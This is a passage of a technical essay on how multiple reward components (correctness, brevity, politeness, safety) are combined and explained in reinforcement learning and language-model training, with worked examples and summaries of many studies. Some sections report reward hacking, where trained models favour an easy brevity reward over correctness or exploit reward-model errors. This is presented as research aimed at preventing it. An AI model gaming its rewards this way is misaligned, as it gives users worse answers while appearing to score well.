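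Suppose the designer wants the highest total for brevity and politeness, with correctness of at least 0.7. If every answer must meet that standard, the blunt note is the best choice. If only the average must meet it, the best policy gives the blunt note five times in six and the one-liner otherwise. This raises the average total for brevity and politeness from 1.3 to 1.42 and keeps average correctness at exactly 0.7, but one user in six gets mostly bad advice.

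A designer who cares about individual cases can constrain how often they break a limit. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) does this for agents with budgets, raising the constraint's multiplier when the share of runs that go over budget exceeds a set rate. It also omits GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation and by response length, because both change the gradient of the constrained objective.

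The carpet example also shows why these methods can be unstable. The blunt note and the one-liner tie when λ is 7/6. Just below that, the one-liner is always best, and just above it, the blunt note is, so training can swing between the two without settling on the right mixture. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) illustrates the general problem with two quantities, x and y. One update changes x to raise the product xy while the other changes y to lower it. The solution is x = y = 0, but each simultaneous step of size α multiplies the distance from it by √(1 + α²), so the pair spirals outwards. Standard guarantees cover only the average of all the policies produced during training, but developers release the last one.

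They damp the swings by anticipating the next change in the gradient. In their language-model test, the multiplier's update uses 2gₜ − gₜ₋₁ instead of the current gradient gₜ. They prove that the last policy and multipliers converge to the optimum, and that a bound on the remaining error shrinks by a constant factor at each step. The proof assumes that some policy satisfies every constraint with some margin, that rewards are bounded, and that the starting model gives every possible response at least some minimum probability. It also assumes exact optimisation over all possible policies.

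For a neural network, the proof needs further assumptions about how smoothly the policy changes with its parameters and how large the error in each update can be. Training then converges only to a neighbourhood of the optimum, whose size depends on the minimum probability. That probability is tiny for long texts. Even if every token had a probability of one half, a 100-token response would have a probability of about 10⁻³⁰. The guarantee may therefore be of little use for a real assistant.

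The experiment trained a 7-billion-parameter model to be helpful subject to a safety constraint. The new method satisfied the constraint and scored higher than the standard method on both helpfulness and safety. But the researchers deliberately chose step sizes large enough to make the standard method unstable, and they updated the model itself with ordinary clipped steps, which the theorem doesn't cover. The result shows that the new method works with large step sizes, but a well-tuned standard method might perform as well.

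### Judging an answer by its worst score

The minimum rule, R = min(r₁, …, rₙ), sets an answer's reward to its lowest score. The plain reply wins with 0.6, ahead of the blunt note with 0.4. Improving any other score doesn't raise the reward, so a full guide with a brevity of 0.1 would gain nothing from becoming more polite. The rule also requires comparable scales, because a metric whose scores are always lower than the others will determine every comparison.

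A smooth minimum gives some credit for the other scores:

R = −β log[(e^(−r₁/β) + … + e^(−rₙ/β)) / n].

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann et al., 2026) derives a formula of this kind for a different problem, uncertainty about a single reward. The formula's output approaches the worst value when β is small and the average when β is large. In the carpet example, the plain reply wins at β = 0.2, the blunt note at β = 0.5 and the one-liner at β = 5. Smoothing makes training easier, but it adds a setting, β, that can change the winner.

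Tchebycheff scalarization measures how far an answer falls short of an ideal point. The designer chooses an ideal score zᵢ and a weight wᵢ for each metric, and the reward is minus the largest weighted shortfall:

R = −max wᵢ(zᵢ − rᵢ).

If every ideal score is 1 and the weights are equal, this method ranks the responses the same way as taking each one's minimum score. With weights of 0.6 for correctness and 0.2 for each of the others, the largest weighted shortfalls are 0.18 for the full guide, 0.12 for the blunt note, 0.24 for the plain reply and 0.48 for the one-liner. The blunt note ranks first because its largest shortfall is the smallest.

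Tchebycheff scalarization can select balanced policies that no weighted sum can. In the earlier example, essays scored (10, 0), single words (0, 10) and paragraphs (4, 4). With an ideal point of (10, 10) and weights of one half, the largest weighted shortfall is 3 for paragraphs and 5 for the other two, so Tchebycheff scalarization selects paragraphs.

There is a smooth version of this rule too. *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2026) uses

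R = −μ log Σ exp(wᵢ(zᵢ − rᵢ)/μ),

which approaches the original rule when μ is small and a weighted sum when μ is large. The method rescales each return using the lowest and highest values seen so far in training, so one unusually bad run can change the exchange rates between metrics. In their language-model experiments, Lu and Jiang used only the smooth version because it was more stable and performed better.

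Smith and colleagues tested another softened minimum on small grid tasks. Their rule converts each metric's estimated future reward x to ln(x + 1) if x is positive and to 1 − e^(−x) otherwise, then adds the results. A gain of 3 therefore counts as 1.4 and a loss of 3 as −19. In BreakableBottles, an agent delivers bottles along a corridor. It can save time by carrying two at once, but it may then drop and break one. In Sokoban, the agent has to move a box out of its way without pushing it into a corner, where the box would be stuck. The table gives average scores over 5,000 training runs, repeated 100 times.

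| Rule | BreakableBottles | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|
| Softened minimum | 6.54 | −10.29 |
| Thresholded priority | 1.81 | 10.76 |
| Plain sum | 1.48 | −14.97 |
| Plain sum, safety reward multiplied by 100 | 6.05 | 10.86 |

The softened minimum did much better than thresholded priority in BreakableBottles during learning, but the best new rule and thresholded priority differed very little afterwards. In the last row, a plain sum with a much larger safety weight came close to the best score in BreakableBottles and slightly exceeded thresholded priority in Sokoban, which suggests that scale mattered more than the shape of the rule. The order of operations also mattered, because the advantage in BreakableBottles disappeared when Smith and colleagues transformed each reward as it arrived instead of the estimated totals.

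### Products and saturating rewards

A product, R = r₁^w₁ × … × rₙ^wₙ, responds to proportional changes in the scores. If the exponents are equal, halving any one score reduces the reward by the same factor, and a zero on any metric makes the whole reward zero. With exponents of 1, the blunt note gets a reward of 0.288, the plain reply 0.216, the one-liner 0.2 and the full guide 0.07.

Measuring a metric in different units doesn't change this ranking, which is an advantage over the weighted sum, but moving the zero point can. If the same metrics ran from 1 to 2 instead of from 0 to 1, the one-liner would come first with 4.80, just ahead of the blunt note with 4.79. Negative scores cause a bigger problem, because two of them multiply to a positive number.

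*C-MORAL* (2026) compared products with averages as rewards for training a language model to improve molecules on several properties. The model scored 33.7% on the paper's success measure before reinforcement learning. Training with GRPO on the arithmetic mean of the scores lowered this to 24.2%, while training on the geometric mean (a product with equal exponents that add up to 1) raised it to 39.7%. The arithmetic mean also reduced the molecules' similarity to the originals from 0.58 to 0.35, so training had favored the other goals over similarity.

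Reward models trained on human comparisons have no natural zero, so their scores can't simply be multiplied. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, get round this by choosing a reference answer for each prompt. If the reward model is right, σ(r − r_ref) is the probability that a person would prefer the new answer to the reference, where σ is the logistic function. They count an answer as good on a metric if a person would prefer it to the reference, and train on

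u = log σ(r₁ − r₁,ref) + … + log σ(rₙ − rₙ,ref).

Adding the logs of probabilities gives the log of their product, so the total is the log of the probability that the answer is good on every metric, provided that the judgements are independent for any given prompt and answer. Suppose one answer has a probability of 0.9 on each of helpfulness and harmlessness, and another has 0.45 on helpfulness and 0.99 on harmlessness. Their raw rewards add up to the same total, but the products of their probabilities are 0.81 and about 0.45.

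The transformed reward also saturates, so an answer gains little once it is clearly better than the reference. Under typical training, raising an answer's probability of beating the reference from 0.99 to 0.999 makes the model ten times as likely to produce it with the raw reward, but only 1.01 times as likely with the transformed one. This weakens the incentive to exploit small differences that a reward model probably can't measure reliably.

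The choice of reference affects which reply ranks first, as the choice of weights does in a weighted sum. If the rewards in the carpet example are ten times the scores in the table, a reference of 5 on every metric ranks the plain reply first, while a reference of 7 ranks the blunt note first. Wang and colleagues note that lowering one metric's reference makes that metric saturate sooner, which shifts training towards the others.

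They trained a small PaLM 2 model to be both helpful and harmless, and compared their rule with the best of nine weighted sums. An answer counted as a success if it beat the starting model's median on both qualities. The transformed rewards did better no matter how far training moved the model from its starting point. The gap was largest after the strongest training, when the raw rewards began to make the model worse. The answers were judged by a larger model trained on the same human comparisons as the reward models, so it may have shared some of their errors. In a test on helpfulness alone, subtracting the reference and applying the log-sigmoid worked only when used together.

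Later work supports saturation but shows a drawback of treating metrics equally. In *C-MORAL*, passing each property through a sigmoid before taking the geometric mean raised the success measure again, from 39.7% to 48.9%. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) proved, in a simplified model, that any rule that treats two yes-or-no rewards alike and scores one success higher than none ends up favouring the easier reward. Wang and colleagues' rule meets those conditions if both references are the same.

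The reason is simple when no answer can earn both rewards. Suppose a model can write a short answer, which always earns the brevity reward, or attempt a correct one, which succeeds with probability ρ. If each reward is 1, the short answer earns 1 and the attempt earns only ρ on average. The theorem does not apply to the minimum and the product because they are zero when an answer earns only one of the two rewards, but this also means they score a long correct answer the same as a short wrong one.

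A large enough weight on correctness can fix the problem. But a question the model gets right one time in ten needs ten times the weight of one it always gets right, and most training sets contain both kinds.

### Rewarding one metric only when another succeeds

A conditioned reward avoids the need to guess the model's success rate. The secondary component rₖ counts only if the primary component rₗ reaches a threshold t:

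r̃ₖ = rₖ if rₗ ≥ t, and 0 otherwise.

A threshold gate reflects the judgement that brevity has value only in a correct answer. With t = 0.7 for correctness in the carpet example, the totals are 1.8 for the full guide, 2.1 for the blunt note, 0.6 for the plain reply and 0.2 for the one-liner. The blunt note scores highest, but at t = 0.9 its total falls to 0.8 and the full guide takes the lead. Verma's correctness gate for the search agent avoids such a sudden drop by increasing the secondary rewards gradually with correctness.

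Li, Woo and colleagues proved that in their simplified model, conditioning leads the policy to try for a correct answer whenever it has any chance of success. In their test on Qwen3-4B with a brevity reward, the version trained with conditioning solved 58.1% of problems within four attempts, compared with 22.0% for the version trained on the sum of the rewards. The conditioned version's responses were 44% shorter than those of a model trained only on correctness.

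The method also chooses the primary metric automatically. It trains the model briefly on each metric alone and picks the one that changes the model least, on the assumption that easily exploited rewards cause large changes. It picked correctness as the primary metric in every test. The method could fail if a metric changed the model little because all the sampled answers had the same score.

Liu and colleagues tested conditioning by repeating their mathematics experiment on DeepSeek-R1-7B, this time giving the length reward only for correct answers. The table shows results on AIME, with both rewards weighted at 1.

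| Training reward | GRPO: accuracy | GRPO: over the limit | GDPO: accuracy | GDPO: over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length rewarded for every answer | 50.2% | 2.1% | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| Length rewarded only for correct answers | 53.3% | 29.2% | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Before training, accuracy was 55.4% and 85.6% of answers were too long, so only conditioning with GDPO improved on both figures. The increase in long answers makes sense because a wrong answer no longer gets any reward for being short, which leaves less incentive to stop early on a hard problem. Changing the length weight also had a more predictable effect after conditioning, with the share of over-long answers rising steadily as the weight fell.

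The higher accuracy may come partly from this looser limit. Liu and colleagues didn't try a weight on the ordinary length reward low enough to let 12.3% of answers exceed the limit. With GDPO, conditioning raised accuracy on only three of five benchmarks, left it unchanged on one and lowered it slightly on the other. With GRPO, it raised accuracy only on AIME and lowered it on three others.

Conditioning stops a wrong answer from earning the secondary reward, but it doesn't limit that reward's effect when every answer is right. *CONCUR* (Leng, Si and colleagues, 2026) shows that GDPO still magnifies small differences in that case. Among eight correct answers, one with a length score 0.01 lower than the rest can receive a larger penalty than a wrong answer does in a group of both right and wrong answers.

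In one experiment, Qwen3-4B-Base was trained with GDPO on mathematics, programming, instruction-following and writing, with a conditioned length reward for each. Removing all the conditioned rewards raised the mathematics score by 7.9 points and lowered the writing score by 5.3. Writing also had a conditioned quality score, so its score may have dropped because that reward was removed, not because the length reward was.

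CONCUR makes the smallest changes to the secondary scores within each group that ensure no answer with a higher primary score gets a lower secondary one. Its default version also gives the same secondary score to every answer with full marks on the primary metric. On three models, CONCUR had a higher average score than seven existing methods and than training without the conditioned rewards. But when the primary metric is either right or wrong, the default version gives every correct answer the same length reward. This protects accuracy but removes the direct incentive to make correct answers shorter, and that incentive may be why the designer added the length reward.

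### Voting between learners

The rules so far combine scores into one reward. Voting keeps a separate learner for each metric and combines their choices when the system acts. If each metric has one vote, and that vote goes to the answer that scores highest on it, the one-liner wins the carpet example by two votes to one. Voting does not account for how badly the winning answer scores on the outvoted metric, and adding a redundant metric gives the same outcome an extra vote.

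Korecki, Dailisan and Carissimo (2023), in *Dynamic Value Alignment Through Preference Aggregation of Multiple Objectives*, tested voting on a simulated crossing of two one-way roads. A learner trained to minimise stops never changed the lights, so traffic flowed freely on one road and waited forever on the other. A learner trained to minimise waiting changed them constantly, which caused many stops.

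Approaching drivers then voted every five seconds on which metric mattered more. Under majority voting, the learner for the winning metric chose the lights. Under proportional voting, the system added the two learners' normalised estimates, weighting each by its metric's share of the vote. Proportional voting is therefore still a weighted sum, but the drivers at the crossing set the weights.

Both voting rules gave a reasonable balance between stops and waiting, and proportional voting did better than majority voting in four of the six traffic conditions. The researchers also compared proportional voting with training one learner on a weighted sum of the two penalties and another on their product. In light traffic, the product did better than proportional voting on both metrics. In heavy traffic, the sum and the product each did badly on one metric, while proportional voting did well on both.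 Multiplying penalties has an obvious weakness, because a zero on either metric makes the total zero, so a controller that eliminates stops gets a perfect score however long the other drivers wait.

The study covered one crossing, two metrics and a population split equally between them. With three or more options, drivers might also gain by voting for something other than their real preference.

*Beyond Compromise* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies a majority-style rule to training language models. When an answer does worse than expected on metric k but the other metrics gain overall, it multiplies k's negative advantage by 2σ(−S/τ), where S is the weighted gain on the other metrics and τ is a temperature. With S = 2 and τ = 1, the negative advantage shrinks to 24% of its original size. This is meant to let training accept temporary losses that lead to a better policy later.

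On Llama-3.1-8B, a language-model judge gave the method an average score of 7.49 for helpfulness and harmlessness, compared with 7.13 for the best alternative. The alternatives did not include a plain weighted sum, so the comparison doesn't show whether discounting drops in individual metrics helped. The rule is also risky for safety because, if safety is the only metric that falls, the method discounts that drop most when the other metrics gain most.

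### Matching the rule to the task

A designer who replaces a weighted sum with another rule still has to choose thresholds or scales, because no rule determines them. In the carpet example, those choices often affected which option won as much as the choice of rule did.

| Rule | Winner in the carpet example | Suitable when | What someone must choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | One-liner (equal weights) | A gain on one metric really can repay a loss on another | Weights and units |
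| Strict priority | Full guide | The main metric has only a few levels, so ties are common | The order of metrics |
| Thresholded priority | Blunt note (threshold 0.7) | More of the main metric is worth little above some level | The threshold and the order |
| Constraint on the average | Blunt note five times in six, otherwise the one-liner | The limit concerns a total or a rate, such as a budget | The limit and the multiplier's step size |
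| Minimum | Plain reply | Every metric is essential and the scales are comparable | Scales and any smoothing |
| Tchebycheff | Blunt note (weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.2) | The best balance lies in a dent that no weights can reach | The ideal point, weights and ranges |
| Product | Blunt note | Every metric has a true zero that means failure | The zero points and exponents |
| Saturating transform | Plain reply (reference 5) or blunt note (reference 7) | Learned reward models are unreliable at high scores | The reference answers |
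| Conditioned reward | Blunt note (threshold 0.7) | A reliable check exists for the main metric and the others are easier to satisfy | The threshold and weights |
| Voting | One-liner | Users' priorities change while the system is running | Who votes, and how to compare the learners' estimates |

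## Can a choice of reward be explained after the fact?

Suppose an assistant trained with weights of 0.4 for correctness, 0.4 for brevity and 0.2 for politeness answers a question about a medicine in one line and leaves out a warning. Anyone who has the weights can tell the user that a point of brevity counts as much as a point of correctness. But they can't determine from the weights whether the brevity component caused the omission, because the model may not have learned the warning, or may have written one-line answers before training began.

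The user might then ask why the designers gave brevity a weight of 0.4 instead of 0.2. Proving that brevity caused the omission would not answer this question. The designers may have wanted to save computing time or to satisfy users who disliked long answers, or they may have copied the number from another project.

### Telling people what a reward favours

For a weighted sum, a designer can show people the features and their weights. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) gives a practical reason to do so: someone who can see where a robot has misunderstood the goal can correct it sooner. *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (Sanneman and Shah, 2022) later compared a broad range of explanation techniques in a series of experiments, using rewards with different numbers of features.

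Showing people the reward directly worked well for both simple and complicated rewards, but giving them complete or nearly complete information increased their workload. The next best technique was abstraction, which groups related features. For a car, one weight for comfort might replace separate weights for braking, swerving and jolting. When the reward had many features, abstractions were associated with a lower workload and better ratings from participants.

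These results depend on what counts as understanding a reward. In the 2023 thesis *Transparent Value Alignment*, Sanneman tested four measures of how well a person's idea of a reward agrees with the real one. A statistical analysis of the results found that this agreement has two separate parts. Feature alignment is how closely the person's features and weights match the system's, and policy alignment is how closely the behaviour the person expects matches what the system would do.

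A person can choose every weight in a reward and still write one that fails. In the Hungry-Thirsty study, more than half of the experts wrote a reward that failed in the harder layout.

Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, tried to predict how well an abstraction would work before showing it to anyone. Their method groups situations so as to maximise

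I(Y; Z) − βI(X; Z).

Here X is a situation's features, Y is its reward and Z is the group it belongs to. I(Y; Z) is the number of bits of information the group carries about the reward, and I(X; Z) is the number it carries about the features. A larger β produces a simpler explanation. Suppose four equally common situations have rewards of 10, 9, 1 and 0. Telling all four apart takes two bits. Grouping them into "good" (9.5 on average) and "bad" (0.5) takes one bit, and a person who remembers only the two averages is never wrong by more than half a point.

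The researchers tested such abstractions in a grid-navigation task and a task of collecting coloured samples. In both, people reported more workload when the explanation contained more bits, and they understood the features and weights better when the groups predicted the reward more accurately. But greater accuracy was associated with better predictions by people of the system's behaviour only in the grid task, perhaps because the colour task used more complicated pictures. An explanation can therefore describe a reward accurately without enabling people to predict what the system will do.

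### Comparing a run with an alternative

A learned reward may have no list of weights to show. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) instead shows part of a run next to an alternative that starts in the same situation, with the average reward for each. In the paper's illustration, a car that drives straight ahead gets 4, and one that swerves towards the other lane gets 2. A viewer might conclude from this pair that the reward penalises swerving, or that it penalises being near the other lane. Distinguishing these explanations would take another pair, such as one with a swerve away from the other lane.

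Their algorithm looks for alternatives that have a very different reward but otherwise resemble the original. It also prefers short alternatives that start at an important moment, that a trained policy might follow, and that differ from the examples already shown. The researchers tested it on a reward learned from 1,000 expert runs in a small grid world, where the player rescues people from a burning building.

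Wehner and colleagues ran the test without human participants. They trained a neural network on 800 pairs and checked how well it predicted the reward for unseen runs. Its predictions correlated with the true values at 0.60 at most, which leaves nearly two thirds of the variation unexplained. A tree search produced more informative pairs than a simpler method, and randomly chosen pairs were much worse.

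The result could overstate or understate what a person would learn. Nobody could absorb 800 pairs, each described by 46 measurements, but a person knows things about fires and rescues that the network did not. The researchers also picked the 46 measurements by hand, so the network could not learn about anything they left out. The evidence so far covers one reward in one simple environment.

### Dividing an expected total by component

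Value decomposition addresses a different request, which is to find out how much each component contributed to a decision. Many agents choose actions by estimating Q(s, a), the total future reward they can expect after taking action a in situation s and then following their current policy. If the reward is a weighted sum, so is this estimate:

Q(s, a) = w₁Q₁(s, a) + … + wₙQₙ(s, a),

where Qᵢ is the expected future total of component i alone. The agent can learn each Qᵢ separately and add them up to choose an action.

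Suppose a car is behind a slow lorry. The table gives invented estimates, already multiplied by their weights.

| Component | Stay behind | Overtake | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journey time | 2 | 6 | +4 |
| Comfort | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Collisions | −0.5 | −2 | −1.5 |
| Total | 1.5 | 3 | +1.5 |

The car overtakes because the expected time savings outweigh the discomfort and the risk. A passenger can now object to a specific part of this explanation, such as the weight on collisions. Doubling that weight would make the two actions equal, since 4 − 1 − 3 = 0.

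That calculation does not predict what a retrained car would do. The estimates assume that the car keeps its current policy after this decision, but a car trained with the doubled weight might learn to wait for a straight stretch of road before overtaking. MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, give the same warning about their own method and add that the estimates are the agent's predictions, which may be wrong.

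The SAC-D method adapts soft actor-critic, an algorithm for continuous actions such as steering. Standard soft actor-critic has two networks that estimate Q and uses the lower estimate to avoid overestimating. Taking the lower estimate for each reward component separately would make the total too low, so SAC-D takes every component from whichever network has the lower total. A variant also adjusts each update to help the component whose estimate is improving least. Across eight simulated tasks, this variant did slightly better than standard soft actor-critic, so keeping the components separate didn't have to reduce performance.

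Estimating each reward component separately exposed problems that a single total would have hidden. In Lunar Lander, the estimates for the landing reward stayed flat after touchdown, even though the reward was getting closer. MacGlashan and colleagues found that the simulator waited many steps before giving the reward, and the agent's observations didn't change during the wait. Telling the agent how long it had been motionless made the predictions much more accurate. The estimates for crashing were sometimes positive, which is impossible for a penalty. Forcing them to stay negative made them easier to interpret but didn't improve the landings.

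### Measuring a component's influence

A component can be large without affecting a decision. If a car will earn 50 for comfort whatever it does, comfort gives it no reason to prefer one action. MacGlashan and colleagues therefore measure how much the direction of the next improvement to an action would change without component i:

Iᵢ = λ‖∇ₐQ − ∇ₐQ₋ᵢ‖,

where λ is a step size, ∇ₐ is the slope with respect to the action, and Q₋ᵢ is the total without that component. They usually divide each result by the sum for all components, to get shares.

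In one run of a difficult walking task, the reward for moving forward had more influence than the penalty for falling at almost every step, except when the robot was about to fall into a pit or got stuck. In Lunar Lander, the penalty for crashing had a lot of influence early in training and less later. The shaping rewards for position, angle and speed remained influential throughout. The researchers saw this as a possible sign that the agent relied on them too much.

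These shares can stay the same even when a weight changes. Because Q is a sum, the formula reduces to λ|wᵢ|‖∇ₐQᵢ‖, the steepness of the component's weighted estimate. For example, if a car at speed a expects 4a for progress and −a² for collisions, its best speed is 2, where the slopes are 4 and −4, so each component has half the influence. Doubling the weight on progress raises the best speed to 4, where the slopes are 8 and −8, so the shares are still equal.

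More generally, the components' slopes sum to zero at the best action unless that action is at the limit of its range, so no component can have a share above one half there. A share above one half may partly reflect how far the policy still is from its best action. The measure is useful for spotting components that do nothing, but it doesn't reliably rank the causes of a decision.

### Causes that a decomposition misses

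Decomposing the final policy does not show how training produced it. In the walking task, an untrained robot is much more likely to fall than to move forward, so the penalty for falling dominated early training and encouraged the robot to stand still. When MacGlashan and colleagues started the penalty's weight at 0.01 and gradually raised it to 1, the robots made more progress early on. Even without this change, the penalty's influence declined later in training, so someone who examined only a finished robot might conclude that the penalty hardly mattered, although it had slowed the robot's learning.

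Value decomposition also suits language models poorly. GRPO has no estimate of Q to divide, because it compares the scores of finished answers. For GRPO on a weighted sum, each answer's advantage can still be split exactly:

Aⱼ = [w₁(r₁ⱼ − mean of r₁) + … + wₙ(rₙⱼ − mean of rₙ)] / (standard deviation of s).

A developer can record how much the brevity and correctness rewards contributed to each update. But adding up those contributions doesn't show how much of the final behaviour each reward produced. If the brevity reward makes short answers more likely at step 10, the model samples more of them at step 11, and the correctness reward then acts on a different set of answers.

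When components interact, there is no unique way to divide even a single score among them. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, and a short answer earns another 1 only if it is correct. A long wrong answer gets 0 and a short correct one gets 2. Correcting the long answer first adds 1, and then shortening it adds another 1. Shortening it first adds nothing, and then correcting it adds 2. So correctness gets credit for one point or two, depending on the order. Averaging over both orders gives 1.5 for correctness and 0.5 for brevity, but this is only a convention. MacGlashan and colleagues studied only rewards that are weighted sums of components, which allows Q to be split into one part per component, although each component may itself be a complicated function of the situation.

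### Do named attributes explain a learned reward model?

Some learned reward models give several named scores instead of one. *Multi-Head ProbeRM* (2026) describes a model that scores an answer on five dimensions and averages them, so each score has a weight of one fifth. It contrasts this with ArmoRM, an earlier reward model that scores 19 attributes and uses a second network to set their weights for each prompt, so no single set of trade-offs between the attributes could be published.

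When scores add up exactly to the total reward, we can see how much each one contributed, but not what each one actually measures. For example, a score labelled "honesty" might rise whenever an answer sounds cautious. *SAFER* (2025) similarly objects that named attributes offer high-level justifications but leave a model's internal features opaque.

Language models that act as judges often score each criterion and then give an overall verdict, but the verdict need not follow from the scores. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) describes a test that tries to predict a judge's verdicts from its own scores, allowing for nonlinear effects and interactions between criteria. The scores accounted for 74% of the variation in GPT-4o mini's verdicts but only 10% for DeepSeek-R1-32B. Some of the unexplained variation may be noise, but a reader who treated DeepSeek-R1-32B's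 scores as the reasons for its verdicts would usually be misled.

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations by editing answers. If the explanation is that a reward model gives higher scores for concrete examples, adding one to the lower-scoring answer should raise its score, and removing one from the higher-scoring answer should lower it. Explanations by GPT-4o passed both tests 35% to 38% of the time on three reward models. Explainers trained on the results of such edits passed 38% to 48% of the time.

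The tests aren't perfect, because a rewrite can also change other qualities. But if a change of any size counted and the edits moved scores at random, about a quarter of the explanations would pass both tests by luck. Most of the explanations failed, so a plausible explanation of a reward model's preferences needs checking before anyone relies on it.

A part of a reward model can also contribute a lot to the score but have little causal effect on it. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) split the final score of two reward models into contributions from 64 parts of each network, then replaced each part's output with its output for a different answer and measured how much the score changed. The largest contributions came mostly from the last layers, but replacing those outputs had little effect in the example Nadaf describes in most detail. The average rank correlation between contribution and effect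 was −0.26 for a model with a single score and −0.03 for ArmoRM, so contributions were not a good guide to causes even in ArmoRM, with its 19 attributes.

This evidence is weak. Each correlation came from a single pair of answers, with only three pairs per model. Replacing an early layer's output also changes everything the network calculates afterwards, so a large effect there doesn't mean that the layer encodes the preference. ArmoRM did use more distinct parts of its network for different qualities than the single-score model, which is a modest point in its favour.

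*Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that training can make components more meaningful. The researchers studied reward models made up of several "experts", each of which scores the answer, and a router that weights the experts for each prompt. Under conventional training, the router weighted all the experts almost equally, and the experts behaved much alike. The researchers added penalties that made the router use few experts per prompt but all of them overall, and that made the experts' preferences less correlated.

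The table compares the results on a large set of human preferences. Description fit is the correlation between the weight an expert receives and whether the prompt matches a written description of that expert. Specialisation is how much more accurate an expert is than the average expert on the prompts where that expert gets the most weight.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Description fit | Specialisation (points) |
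|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional experts | 84.8% | 0.29 | 0.1 |
| Experts trained with the penalties | 83.8% | 0.38 | 15.1 |
| SARM | 75.7% | 0.09 | 2.5 |

*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) presents SARM, which breaks a reward model's internal activity into many features that GPT-4o then labels. GPT-4o labelled one feature as being about privacy, respect and responsible communication. SARM's low score in the audit is some evidence that such labels can sound more informative than they are, although the audit's measures are better suited to models with a router.

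In a separate test, Wang, Mu and colleagues gave all the weight to the expert associated with a quality such as clarity or creativity. This corrected more than 60% of the choices the model had got wrong without that expert. Randomly chosen experts also changed many choices, so only part of the effect came from picking the right one.

The experts explain less than the results suggest, because their descriptions mostly concern the kind of prompt, such as a competition mathematics problem or a request for a summary. These descriptions show when the model uses an expert, but not whether that expert rewards correctness, length or confidence. Multi-attribute models are therefore easier to explain only if a fixed formula combines the scores into the total and somebody has tested what each score responds to. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) covers part of that test by proposing metrics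 for how much wanted and unwanted features affect a reward model's scores.

### One policy, many possible rewards

Behaviour alone can't show which reward produced it. For example, given the assistant's four invented policies, scored as before, three designers with quite different priorities would all end up with the thorough one.

| Weights (correctness, brevity, politeness) | Thorough | Terse | Courtly | Rambling |
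|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.52 |

The thorough policy beats the terse one when 2w₁ + 3w₃ > 6w₂, and it beats the courtly one when 2w₁ + w₂ > 2w₃. About 26% of all possible weightings satisfy both conditions, and across them the weight on correctness, w₁, ranges from 27% to 100% of the total. Statisticians call such weights partially identified, meaning that the evidence rules out some values but is not enough to determine a single one.

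More evidence narrows the range. Knowing that the terse policy also scored higher than the courtly one would rule out the last row of the table. At the usual discount factors, Skalse and Abate's theorem implies that a complete ranking of trajectories would determine an ordinary reward's returns except for scale and a constant. But a trained system's behaviour shows at most which policy scored highest, and it may not show even that, because real training can miss the best policy.

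Other changes to a reward, such as doubling every reward or adding potential-based shaping, do not change the best policy. Wehner and colleagues also mention adding a constant, which preserves the best policy when every run has the same length but can change it when the agent can end a run early. In the grid where each move gives a reward of -1, adding 2 to every step would make wandering forever more rewarding than reaching the goal.

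This freedom can help explain what a reward favours. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, describes a method by Jenner and Gleave that uses potential-based shaping to turn a reward into an equivalent one that is easier to display. But the simpler version may no longer contain the terms the designer wrote, so it doesn't help explain why the designer wrote them.

The data behind learned rewards is ambiguous in the same way. *Features as Rewards* (2026) notes that a flexible reward model can fit limited data in many ways. If the correct answers in a set of comparisons are also the longer ones, a reward for correctness and a reward for length fit equally well. The two rewards would disagree only on new answers, perhaps after training had already made the model's answers too long.

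Someone who recovered the exact reward would still not know the reasons for it. A weight of 0.4 on brevity could have come from a survey of users or from a typing error.

### When nobody wrote the reasons down

We can learn why designers chose a reward only if they recorded their reasons, and often they didn't. Most of the practitioners Booth and colleagues surveyed tuned their rewards by trial and error, and nine of the ten driving papers Knox and colleagues studied left out part of the reward or its settings. OpenAI has offered an explanation for its withdrawn update, but calls it an early assessment.

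A rationale written afterwards can fit almost any choice of reward. Suppose a designer tries twelve sets of weights and keeps 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 because the answers look good. The designer might then say that correctness matters most. If the answers had looked better at 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the designer could have said that users value correctness and brevity equally. Both explanations match the weights, but in each case the designer would have chosen them because the answers looked good.

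A simple way to test a rationale is to check which weights it would have ruled out. "A right answer is worth three points of brevity" would have excluded the second set of weights if the designer had written it before training, but written afterwards, it excludes only weights the designer had already rejected.

Language-model judges can also choose the weights a rubric leaves out, without anyone noticing. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two answers about getting to a campus. One names two ways to travel and mentions the cost, while the other recommends a single option in a few words. The rubric lists all four qualities without weights. The first answer wins by 0.70 to 0.30 if its two qualities are weighted 0.35 each and the other two 0.15 each, and loses by the same margin if the weights are swapped.

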